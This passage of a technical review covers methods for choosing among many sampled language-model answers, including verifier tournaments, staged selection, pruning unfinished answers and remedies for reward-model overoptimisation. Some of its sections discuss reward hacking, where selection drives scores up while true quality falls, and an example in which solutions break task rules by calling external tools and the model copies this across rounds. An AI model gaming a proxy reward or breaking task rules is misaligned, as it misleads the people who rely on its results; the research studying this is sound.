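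Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each wrote eight answers per problem in five domains: two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, completing a chess move legally, and finding a strong one. Smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, verified the answers. The aspect tournament gave the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro on legal chess moves, where majority voting got 99.0% and the tournament 98.7%.

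Guan and Du included two more comparisons that show where the gain comes from. In one, the same verifiers approve or reject each answer separately, and the answer with the most approvals wins. In the other, the tournament stays the same, but the judge is only asked which solution is better. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| Method of selection | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
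| Majority voting | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Highest reward model score | 68.0% | 30.1% | 11.7% | 58.3% |
| Most approvals from five aspect verifiers | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Tournament, one general verdict per match | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% |
| Tournament, five general verdicts per match | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Tournament, five aspect verdicts per match | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

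A tournament with a general judge was not clearly better than choosing the answer with the highest reward model score. Across Gemini and GPT-5.2 and all five domains, the version with five general verdicts did better than the reward model in three of ten cases, worse in six and the same in one. It also did worse than separate approvals by aspect in nine of the ten. The tournament format alone therefore does not explain the success of the aspect method. The questions the judge is asked matter at least as much, and comparing answers in pairs improves the choice further once those questions are good.

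In the table, asking the same general question five times instead of once raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points, while asking about five different aspects raised it by 5 to 16. Five verdicts on the same question probably share many errors. Verdicts on five aspects may share errors too, but accuracy rose steadily as Guan and Du added verifiers, so each one seems to have provided new information.

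The lead over separate approvals is less certain than it looks from the count of 14 out of 15. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the 95% interval for the difference was above zero in seven of ten cases. Guan and Du did not test the differences for Qwen. The reward model in the comparison had only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

When a correct answer met a wrong one, the verifiers' vote favoured the correct one in 78.4% to 92.3% of matches, depending on the model and domain. The rate was 87.9% for GPT-5.2 on legal chess moves, where 57% of single answers were correct. Putting these two averages into the formula for f′ predicts 97% accuracy after three rounds, but the tournament reached only 70%. The formula applies to one problem at a time, and problems differ greatly. On 20% of the problems, none of the eight answers was correct, so no selection method could have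 succeeded.

All these tournaments were small. Guan and Du sampled at most 16 answers per problem, *Reward Reasoning Model* 32, and the other two studies 64. The answers a reward model selects sometimes get worse only after hundreds or thousands of samples, so these results can't rule out the same decline in larger tournaments.

### Cost, order and ties

With eight answers, the aspect tournament makes 70 judging calls: seven matches, five verifiers and two orders of presentation. Separate approvals take 40 calls, and a reward model scores each answer once. Each tournament call also processes two solutions, so Guan and Du estimate that the tournament can need up to about four times as much input text as the approval method. It is also slower, because each round must wait for the previous one. Judges that write out their reasoning require still more computation. Liu and colleagues name the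 time taken as their method's main limitation.

Guan and Du ask each verifier twice, with the order of the answers reversed, because language models often favour an answer for its position. If the two verdicts conflict, they choose at random. GPT-5-mini, comparing GPT-5.2's answers, chose the one presented first only 32% to 36% of the time. With Gemini's models, the range was 43% to 49%.

Asking the verifier in both orders and flipping a coin when the verdicts conflict removes position bias, but is no more accurate on average than asking once in a random order. Suppose the verifier always picks one of the two answers, and picks the correct one with probability s when it comes first and t when it comes second. Asking once in a random order gives the correct verdict with probability (s + t)/2. Asking in both orders gives s + t correct verdicts on average, and flipping a coin when they conflict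 is equivalent to picking one of the two verdicts at random, so the accuracy is again (s + t)/2. In a panel, treating a conflict as an abstention could do better, since a random vote can cancel an informed one.

When both answers in a match are wrong, a judge that has to pick a winner still advances one of them, which wastes a place in the next round. Liu and colleagues' tournament avoids this by removing both.

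### Does the bracket matter?

A bad draw can eliminate a good answer early, but the effect seems small. Guan and Du repeated their tournaments with five random draws per problem. With GPT-5.2, accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 84.0% on AIME and from 68.7% to 71.3% on legal chess moves.

Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2022), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, found the same for sport. They simulated tournaments among 32 players a million times under each of six sets of winning probabilities, three of them based on ratings from chess, football and tennis. Seeding, which keeps the strongest players apart in the early rounds, improved accuracy by up to 10% when the organisers knew the true ranking. With realistic ratings, it improved accuracy by at most 3%.

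Liu and colleagues' tournament never pairs two solutions with the same final answer, and it stops when all the remaining solutions have the same answer. This avoids matches between solutions that are probably both right or both wrong, but it also favours common answers. If there are two correct solutions and two that share a wrong answer, a judge that has p = 0.8 and always names one winner will return a correct solution 86% of the time with a random bracket and 90% of the time with Liu and colleagues' rule. With one correct solution and three that share a wrong answer, the correct one has to win three matches in a row under their rule instead of two, so its chance drops from 64% to 51%.

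In double elimination, an answer is out only after two losses, so the tournament takes about twice as many matches. Guan and Du tried it on the two chess tasks. With GPT-5.2, accuracy on legal moves rose from 70.0% to 72.3%, but move quality on the other task fell slightly. With Gemini, both results improved a little.

In a round-robin, every answer meets every other, so an answer can still win after one unlucky loss. Eight answers require 28 matches, compared with 7 in single elimination. On legal chess moves with GPT-5.2, picking the answer with the most wins gave 75.7%, compared with 70.0% for single elimination and 80% for a perfect selector. Guan and Du conclude that single elimination captures most of the available signal, but the round-robin closed more than half of the gap between single elimination and a perfect selector.

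The gain was much smaller in mathematics. *Reward Reasoning Model* converted the results of a round-robin into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and picked the highest-rated answer. With the 32-billion-parameter judge and one verdict per match, this gave 90.3%, compared with 90.0% for the knockout. The gain was small partly because a perfect selector would have reached only 91.7%. Chen and colleagues also found only minor differences between their league and their knockout. In the league, with 16 answers, comparing each with four or five others was about as accurate as comparing it with all 15.

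Extra matches seem to help more against new opponents than against the same one. In the simulations by Sziklai and colleagues, playing each knockout match three times reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs in the final ranking by less than 8%. Running two knockouts with different draws and combining the results did better, with only twice as many matches as a single knockout. But these figures measure the accuracy of the whole ranking, and a developer usually needs only the winner.

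More entrants can also make it harder to find the best one. According to Ryvkin and Ortmann (2008), cited by Sziklai and colleagues, this happens in knockouts and round-robins among players whose abilities have a heavy-tailed distribution. As the number of players grows, the chance that the best one wins rises over some ranges and falls over others. The winner can still be better even when that chance is lower. A tournament with a thousand entrants may rarely pick the best of them, but its winner can be far better than that of a tournament with one entrant, which always picks the best of its field.

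## What changes when selection is done in stages or groups?

In hierarchical selection, a program narrows the pool of answers in stages. It may split the answers into groups, pick a winner from each and then choose among the winners. Or it may use a scorer that needs little compute to make a shortlist, then a judge that needs more compute to make the final choice.

If one reward model makes every decision and its scores are fixed, selecting in stages gives the same result as selecting from all the answers at once. If a program splits 64 answers into eight groups of eight, the highest-scoring answer wins its group and then beats the other group winners. The reward model still has to score all 64 answers, so grouping offers only practical savings, such as holding one group in memory at a time. Grouping also doesn't protect against overoptimisation, because the winner is still the best of 64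 by proxy score.

### What a second scorer adds

Staging can improve the choice if a later stage adds new information. Suppose the quality of the 64 answers is normally distributed, and two scorers each give normally distributed scores that correlate 0.7 with quality. The table shows the expected quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above the average answer, for three degrees of overlap between the scorers' errors.

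| Method | Scores computed | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer chooses from all 64 | 64 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| First scorer picks eight group winners, second chooses | 72 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| First scorer keeps its top eight, second chooses | 72 | 1.80 | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| First scorer keeps its top eight, average of both chooses | 72 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.64 |
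| Average of both chooses from all 64 | 128 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 1.64 |

The 1.80 is the sum of two parts. The top eight answers average 1.61 on the first score, so their average quality is 0.7 × 1.61, or 1.13. Choosing among them by the second score adds about 0.67. This second part is an approximation that treats quality and the second score as jointly normal among the eight, with variances reduced by range restriction. The other staged figures use similar approximations and could be off by 0.01 or 0.02.

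The second scorer helps because the first stage did not select on its errors. Among the eight finalists, the first score's correlation with quality drops from 0.7 to about 0.39, while the second score's drops only to about 0.61. The first score is still somewhat informative about the finalists, and ignoring it in the final choice loses 0.08. With half-shared errors, ignoring it loses almost all the benefit of the second scorer. If the errors are identical, the second scorer adds nothing because both scorers rank the answers the same way.

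The shortlist should be of moderate length if the second scorer alone makes the final choice. Four finalists give about 1.81 and sixteen about 1.75. Sending all 64 answers to the second scorer gives 1.64 again, because the first score is then unused.

Answers are usually pruned first because the better scorer takes more compute. If the second scorer's correlation with quality is 0.9 and its errors are independent of the first's, using it on all 64 answers gives an expected quality of 2.11. Using it on only the first scorer's top eight gives about 2.06, with an eighth as many calls to the second scorer.

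The second stage can also use the same model in a different way. In their image experiments, Rawal and colleagues scored every image and then compared all pairs among the top three. This was one of two mixed strategies that consistently beat the alternatives, which included a knockout bracket. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) similarly splits judging into making a shortlist and then deciding within it.

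*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) divides the judging budget more finely. A verifier first checks each candidate once against a list of items. It then uses the rest of its budget on the checks that are most uncertain and could still change the ranking, giving priority to candidates near the cut-off and to checks that use less of the budget. Finally, it compares the top two candidates directly, in both orders.

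### Stopping unfinished answers early

A program can save more by discarding answers before the language model has finished writing them. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of this in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. Short texts take up little memory, so one graphics processor can start thousands of answers even though it could not hold them all at full length. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the program discards a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. The rest continue until memory fills up again. The program then selects the finished answer with the highest score.

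One example used 1,000 answers, each scored after 256 tokens (the pieces of text a language model writes in). Stopping every answer that then scored lower than the eventual winner would have saved about 85% of the tokens. A developer can't know this cut-off in advance, so the method discards a fixed fraction of answers instead.

Speculative rejection on one processor reached proxy scores that would have taken ordinary best-of-n 16 to 32 processors, or roughly 2,000 to 4,000 complete answers. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the answers chosen by speculative rejection with those from best-of-120.

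| Model writing the answers | Wins for best-of-3,840 | Wins for speculative rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 53% | 56% |

The method saves computation, but it does not make the reward model more accurate. A developer who uses it to imitate a much larger n also takes on that larger n's risk of overoptimisation.

Rejecting answers before they are finished also risks discarding one that starts badly and ends well. The risk depends on how strongly early and final scores are correlated. Suppose the scores are jointly normal and a program drops the lower-scoring half of 1,000 unfinished answers. With a correlation of 0.7, it loses the eventual top scorer about once in 800 attempts. This rises to 3% with a correlation of 0.5 and 16% with 0.3. Sun, Haider and colleagues expect the correlation to vary between prompts and suggest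 adapting the rejection rate to each one. They also point out that reward models are normally trained on complete answers, so unfinished answers differ from their training data.

The losses are also systematic. A solution that tries a wrong approach, notices the mistake and recovers will always look weak at an early check. Sampling more such solutions does not help if the program keeps discarding them.

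### Matching answers of similar strength

Groups and knockouts eliminate answers, but a judge can also concentrate on the strongest answers without eliminating any. The Swiss system, common in chess, does this by pairing players with similar results in each round. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) describes it as a way to rank many players in relatively few rounds. If the better player always wins, three rounds among eight players correctly place the best and worst players, but not those in the middle. That takes 12 matches, compared with 7 for a knockout.

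*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to language models that judge their own solutions. The model reads two solutions at a time and rates each from 1 to 10. A solution's standing is its share of wins, with each match weighted by the gap between the two ratings, so a 9–3 win counts six times as much as a 6–5 win. The first matches give every solution a minimum number of opponents. The program then sorts the solutions by standing and pairs neighbours it has not yet compared.

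Pairing neighbours makes matches more informative under the Bradley–Terry model. If one side wins with probability p, the information a match gives about the difference in scores is proportional to p(1 − p), so an even match gives about five times as much as one that the favourite wins 95% of the time. This assumes that the judge's errors follow the model.

With 16 solutions per problem, this method beat separate ratings by the same model. Accuracy on programming-contest problems rose from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B. On real software bugs, with eight candidate fixes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy was 33.3% with comparisons, 28.3% with separate ratings and 26.3% without selection. Separate ratings often failed because too many solutions got full marks. On one problem, 12 of the 16 solutions received 10 out of 10, and the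 one chosen was too slow to pass the tests.

Singh and colleagues also tested the pairing rule. With 48 comparisons per problem, pairing similar solutions gave 76.3% accuracy on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, compared with 72.5% for random pairs. The difference is five problems.

### Comparing every answer with a few leaders

The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament, from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, chooses a few leading answers and compares every other answer with them. It has three steps:

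1. The program arranges the N answers in a random ring, and the judge compares each with its two neighbours. Every answer appears once in first position and once in second, which balances out position bias on average.
2. The k answers with the best results become pivots.
3. The judge compares each remaining answer with every pivot, and the pivots with one another. The answer with the highest average result wins.

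A result here is a probability instead of a win or a loss. The judge's scores for the two answers go into the Bradley–Terry formula, so a narrow lead counts for less than a wide one. The number of comparisons is at most

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

which is 74 for 20 answers and three pivots. A full round-robin takes 190.

The paper tested the method with 20 attempts per task on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents. The table gives the total comparisons across the benchmark.

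| Method | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | none | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1, largest budget | 9,800 | 65.5% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Full round-robin | 13,111 | 67.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the first comparisons. V1's smallest budget adds 12 points, and a full round-robin, which uses nearly ten times as many comparisons, adds less than 3 more. The selection methods differ little for a benchmark of this size, where each task counts for 1.1 points.

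Averaging the results corrects for pivots playing more matches, but not for differences in the strength of opponents. Pivots mostly meet weaker answers, while the others mostly meet pivots, so an answer that does badly in the ring is unlikely to win later. This makes the ring much like a first-stage cut based on only two comparisons. Swiss tournaments have a related difficulty, because it is unclear how to weigh a player's points against the strength of its opponents.

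### Random groups of four

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, tested whether careful pairing is worthwhile. Their method, SCORPIO, shuffles the answers, splits them into groups of four and has the model rate all four in one call. It repeats this with new random groups, then picks the answer with the highest average rating. With 128 answers, one round takes 32 calls. Unlike group-winner selection, SCORPIO does not eliminate answers within groups.

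The tests used GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, each judging 128 of its own answers per problem. The problems came from a mathematics competition (HMMT), the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems and a set of puzzles. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than that of the better alternative (V1 or repeated separate ratings), and it matched that alternative's best result with 17% to 41% less compute. On programming, all three methods reached similar accuracy. SCORPIO also beat the pivot tournament by 8 percentage points on mathematics and matched it on programming with two thirds of the compute.

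One mathematics problem shows how reading answers together can help. It asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, and the correct answer is 1/576. Of the 128 solutions, 45 were correct, but 67 gave 576 because they relied on the false assumption that each number was greater than 1, so majority voting fails. One of the wrong solutions got full marks in 19 of 20 ratings when rated alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 ratings when rated in random groups of four. In one such group, the disagreement between final answers led the model to identify the false assumption.

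On programming problems, groups of eight solutions produced more systematic errors than smaller groups, perhaps because comparing so many at once is harder.

### Noise and bias in the judge's ranking

To find out why extra judging stops helping, Buvanesh and colleagues measured ranking error, the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the incorrect answer scores at least as high. They ran each scoring method 20 times on the same answers. If the method misorders a particular pair with probability p, that pair's expected error splits into two parts:

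p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Variance is large when the method orders the pair differently from run to run. It is zero when the method always gives the same order, even if that order is wrong, whereas squared bias is zero only when the order is always right.

For example, suppose a judge misorders 90% of pairs with probability 0.4 and the other 10% with probability 0.6. The ranking error is 42%, of which 18 points are squared bias and 24 are variance. As more ratings are averaged, the judge eventually orders the first kind of pair correctly every time and the second kind incorrectly every time. The error falls to 10%, all of it bias. So bias can fall too at first, but it levels off once the only errors left are on pairs the judge misorders more often than not.

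Going from 10 to 20 rounds of SCORPIO reduced variance by 19% to 28% but changed squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Extrapolating the fitted curves well beyond the data, to unlimited judging, puts bias's share at 91% to 99%. Across the two models and three kinds of problem, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below pass@128, the accuracy of a perfect selector.

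V1's rankings varied more from run to run than SCORPIO's, probably because V1 pairs similar answers, which are harder to tell apart. V1 still varied more when SCORPIO used groups of two, so SCORPIO's larger groups were not the only cause. But V1's pairing sometimes reduced bias. With GPT-OSS-20B, V1 had less bias than SCORPIO on programming but more on mathematics, and with Qwen3.5-4B it had less on both at high budgets. Comparing similar answers may expose flaws that easier comparisons miss, while making the verdicts noisier. Overall, SCORPIO's ranking error was similar to V1's or lower.

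This seems to conflict with V1's own test, in which pairing similar answers beat random pairing. One test used 16 answers and the other 128, and a lead of five problems is not strong evidence. The random methods also differed. SCORPIO rates every answer equally often and averages the ratings, whereas choosing pairs at random can leave some answers with few comparisons, and an answer's share of wins depends on which answers it was compared with. Neither paper separates these explanations.

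When Buvanesh and colleagues increased the pool from 8 to 128 answers with GPT-OSS-20B, V1's accuracy rose only modestly, and its gap to a perfect selector grew from about 5 to 11 points on programming and from 6 to 11 on mathematics.

The limit also appeared with a much stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, then judged summaries of the attempts in groups of four. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, and again variance kept falling while bias did not. Better selection could still improve newer models' results considerably. On Terminal-Bench 4, a perfect selector choosing among five attempts would add 13.0 points to the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points to that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

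### When selection guides further writing

Ranking errors can do more damage when the surviving answers shape later ones. Buvanesh and colleagues also used SCORPIO to prune unfinished solutions. Every 2,048 tokens, for up to four rounds, the model estimated each solution's chance of eventually being correct, and the program dropped the lowest-rated quarter. They instructed the model not to penalise a solution merely for being incomplete. On programming, this beat the better of two other pruning methods by 10 points with GPT-OSS-20B and 12 with Qwen3.5-4B. Rating each unfinished solution three times instead of once added 2 to 6 points across the tasks, but the results still fell short of a perfect selector's.

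In another test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly read small sets of its own solutions and wrote improved ones. Without selection between rounds, enlarging the pool from 8 to 128 solutions lowered final programming accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, some solutions broke the rules by trying to call external tools. Their share grew from 5.8% to 40% over ten rounds as the model copied the mistake from earlier solutions. Keeping only the top half after each round reduced that share to almost zero and raised accuracy on the problem from 40% to 87%.

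### Bringing in a different judge

If the remaining errors come from bias, a judge with different errors should help more than further rounds with the same one. Buvanesh and colleagues had other models rank Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, using 20 rounds of SCORPIO. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. However, GPT-OSS-20B is a more capable model, so the gain may simply reflect a better judge.

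The overlap in errors is easier to measure with Gemma-4-E4B, because its bias on programming was about the same as Qwen's. The two models disagreed on 13.9% of correct–incorrect pairs, with Gemma right on 7.7% and Qwen on 6.2%. Qwen misordered about 23% of these pairs in total, so Gemma was right on only about a third of the pairs Qwen got wrong and made the same mistake on the rest. A second judge of this kind adds information, but less than the independent scorer in the example with 64 answers.

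## What prevents the decline, and what does it cost?

A developer with only one reward model can still limit the damage from its errors. They can put less weight on the highest ranks, or use other information to reorder the answers so that the calibration curve no longer falls at the highest ranks. Putting less weight on the highest ranks gives up some of the gain whenever the top-scoring answers really are the best.

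### Sampling fewer answers

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing n before the decline. In the split-half tests described earlier, Gui and colleagues chose the stopping point using answers already marked right or wrong. If the four highest-scoring answers were less accurate than average on one half of the prompts, the researchers capped n at the value that gave the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they left n at 32. They then measured the effect on the other half.

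Across all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32 (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7). Almost all of this came from the six failing combinations on short Python exercises, where the gain was 9.2 points. With Starling, the larger InternLM2 and Nemotron, a single answer was better than any selection, so the best cap was one answer, which means not using the reward model.

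A softer selection rule, of the kind described below, did about as well, gaining 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six failing combinations. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

To set the cap, the developer needs marked answers for each task, and new ones after every change to the language model. The cap offers no assurance about sample sizes larger than the marked pool.

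The early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues doesn't need answers marked as correct or incorrect. As samples arrive, a program fits two overlapping normal distributions to their scores. It assumes the distribution with the higher mean represents correct answers and the other represents incorrect ones. If the lower group's scores vary more, the program estimates the crossover n* and stops once it has drawn that many samples, but never before 32. It selects the highest-scoring answer drawn so far.

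Yano and colleagues saw the most overoptimisation with the reward model RAMO. With that model, stopping early gave higher accuracy than standard best-of-n on the affected problems and used far fewer samples. It brought no gain on problems where accuracy kept rising with more samples, and they acknowledge that stopping early is in principle the wrong choice there.

The rule tends to stop late because accuracy peaks before the crossover. In one earlier example, the peak was at about 15 samples and the crossover at 259. The rule also assumes that the two groups of scores correspond to correct and incorrect answers. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the program will still find a higher and a lower group. Yano and colleagues found such mix-ups to be rare with their reward models and added a safeguard, but they say that problems where incorrect answers score higher on average need further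 work.

### Choosing less sharply

Instead of sampling less, a program can keep all its samples and be less strict about taking the top one. Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to

e^(λ × score)

If λ is zero, every answer is equally likely to be chosen. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Because the probabilities depend on the gaps between scores, they change if every score is multiplied by ten, while best-of-n would still pick the same answer. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this sensitivity to scale in their analysis by first converting scores to ranks.

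When selection uses ranks and a fixed λ, quality stops depending on n once the pool is large. An answer at rank u becomes more likely by a factor proportional to e^(λu), however many other samples there are. The developer can then add samples without reducing quality, but a badly chosen λ does as much harm as a badly chosen n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive bounds on the KL divergence that soft best-of-n produces.

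Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm tunes how strongly selection favours high proxy scores, using a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a measure of true quality. It finds the point where favouring high scores slightly more would no longer raise expected true quality. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which true quality and proxy-score rank are uncorrelated among the selected answers.

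One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with a proxy score that equalled true quality except among the highest scorers, where the relationship was reversed. With the top 5% reversed, soft selection with the best λ beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% in expected quality from about n = 50. Another test used small, newly trained proxies with 44 million parameters and Coste and colleagues' collection of 12,600 answers per prompt. Soft selection matched best-of-n's peak quality there and did not decline. When a proxy was misleading at every n, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

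HedgeTune assumes that expected quality changes direction at most once. This is not always true, so the algorithm can settle on a lower peak, or even on a low point between two peaks. It also needs true-quality scores, but only for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a stronger reward model that would take too much computation for everyday use.

They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random number of samples: one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. It closely imitates the exponential weighting that achieves a given proxy score with the least possible KL divergence, exceeding that minimum by at most 0.007 nats. This makes it a convenient substitute for a model trained with a KL penalty, but it offers little protection of its own. The chance that its winner ranks below u is

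u × e^(−μ(1 − u))

With an average of 32 samples, the winner comes from the top 2% of answers 47% of the time, compared with 48% for best-of-32. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the winner's true quality also rose and then fell.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use linear weights instead of exponential ones. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the weight

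(score − threshold) / β

or zero if the score is below the threshold. The program sets the threshold so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The next table applies the rules to the four scores from the first example in this reference.

| Answer | Proxy score | Best-of-4 | Soft best-of-n, λ = 10 | Linear weights, β = 0.1 |
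|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| B | 0.8 | 100% | 83% | 75% |
| C | 0.6 | 0% | 11% | 25% |
| D | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

With linear weights, selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most roughly the range of possible scores divided by β. A rare answer with an extreme score therefore stays rare, however many samples the program draws. The limit also reduces the number of samples needed. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the method needs on the order of ten, times a logarithmic factor. The same accept-or-reject procedure with exponential weights could need e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

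Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-8,192, using four reward models and answers from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, linear weights | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
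| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The clearest benefit was on GSM8K with OASST, where best-of-n had done worse than a single answer. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192.

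Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between exponential and linear weights separately for each prompt. Both belong to one family,

[1 + (α − 1)x]^(1/(α − 1))

where x is the score divided by a constant. The formula approaches eˣ as α approaches 1 and becomes the linear 1 + x at α = 2. To choose α, the program looks at how densely the answers crowd together near the maximum score. Hsu and colleagues model the share of answers within a distance u of the maximum as u^(1/κ), with scores between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, only 0.01% of answers score above 0.99, and the program selects boldly. If κ is 2, 10% do, and the program selects more cautiously. They call the crowded case heavy-tailed, although elsewhere the term usually describes rare scores far above the rest.

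They report better results than with any fixed rule on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of models. The method's main attraction is that it needs no marked answers. That is also a reason for doubt, because the spread of the top scores predicted failure poorly in Gui and colleagues' tests. But that spread is a different measure of the upper tail, and Gui and colleagues could not compare the two methods directly because their scores were not normalised in the way required.

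### Distrusting unusual answers

Softer selection discounts all high-scoring answers alike. If reward models fail mostly on answers unlike their training data, penalising only those answers should work better.

Jinnai and colleagues' regularised best-of-n adds a bonus to each answer's score for resembling the other samples, so an unusual answer needs a bigger lead in reward score to win. As reported earlier, the bonus helped mainly when the judge of the final answers had little in common with the reward model used for selection. The developer has to choose the size of the bonus, and the program has to compare every pair of answers (8,128 comparisons for 128 samples).

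Yu and colleagues look for unusual answers inside the reward model itself. Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations at one layer. The training texts are ordinary answers from the language model, so nobody has to label them. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unfamiliar ones, and the selection rule uses the size of its mistakes as a penalty:

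adjusted score = score − λ × (prediction error)²

The idea reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a program for reaching situations it predicts badly.

Yu and colleagues tested caution on up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with OASST as the reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, show how well it works on unfamiliar problems. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

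| Selection by | GSM8K, best n → 512 | MATH-500, best n → 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n → 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. But on the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error worked best. Much of the benefit there came from relying less on a poor reward model, and the experiment does not show how much the penalty would help with a good one.

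On GSM8K, the penalty worked better when the small network predicted the reward model's activations than when it predicted the output of a random network. With activations as the target, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% with the penalty weighted at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the random network's output as the target, the best accuracy was 74.9%.

Caution requires two extra passes per answer, one through the small network and one through the first layers of the reward model. Yu and colleagues estimate that this takes computation on the same order as the scoring, and the passes can run in parallel. Caution can also penalise an exceptionally good answer for being unusual. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n by a margin that grows at least in proportion to √(log n), but only in a simplified linear model with strong assumptions.

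### Adding evidence

An ensemble scores every answer with several reward models, then averages the scores, takes the lowest one, or subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. Taking the lowest score protects against an answer that one model overrates, as long as another model does not overrate it too.

Coste and colleagues repeated the OpenAI experiment with ensembles in 2023 and found that the ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues were more cautious that year, writing in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

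Shared errors limit how much an ensemble can help. Suppose five reward models each have a correlation of 0.7 with quality, in the jointly normal model. If their errors are independent, their average score has a correlation of 0.91 with quality. If each pair's errors are correlated at 0.5, that figure is only 0.78, and even an unlimited number of such models would raise it only to 0.81. Five models also take five times as much computation to train and run. Later methods such as caution are meant to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

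For questions with a short final answer, agreement among the samples provides evidence with almost no extra computation. Majority of the Bests combines voting with best-of-n. It repeatedly draws a small set of answers from the pool, finds the highest scorer in each set, and returns the final answer that wins most often. Suppose one wrong answer out of 128 has the highest score. Best-of-128 always returns it. A random set of 16, drawn with replacement, contains it only 12% of the time, so the wrong answer loses the vote if another final answer wins more than 12% of the sets. The set size has to be chosen as carefully as n, because the wrong answer appears in more of the sets as they get larger and can win the vote again.

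Best-of-Majority discards final answers that appear too rarely in the pool, then picks from the rest by score. It was designed for tasks in which a system may submit several answers and only the best one counts, but the frequency filter also works when the system submits only one.

Both methods suit the kind of failure that Li and colleagues found, in which the highest-scoring wrong answers were mostly rare. Neither works for essays or other texts that have no final answer to count. Both also discard rare correct answers. If 1% of a model's answers are correct, a pool of 128 contains at least one correct answer 72% of the time, but a filter that requires a share of 5% will almost always remove it. Majority voting has the same weakness.

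### Allowing no winner

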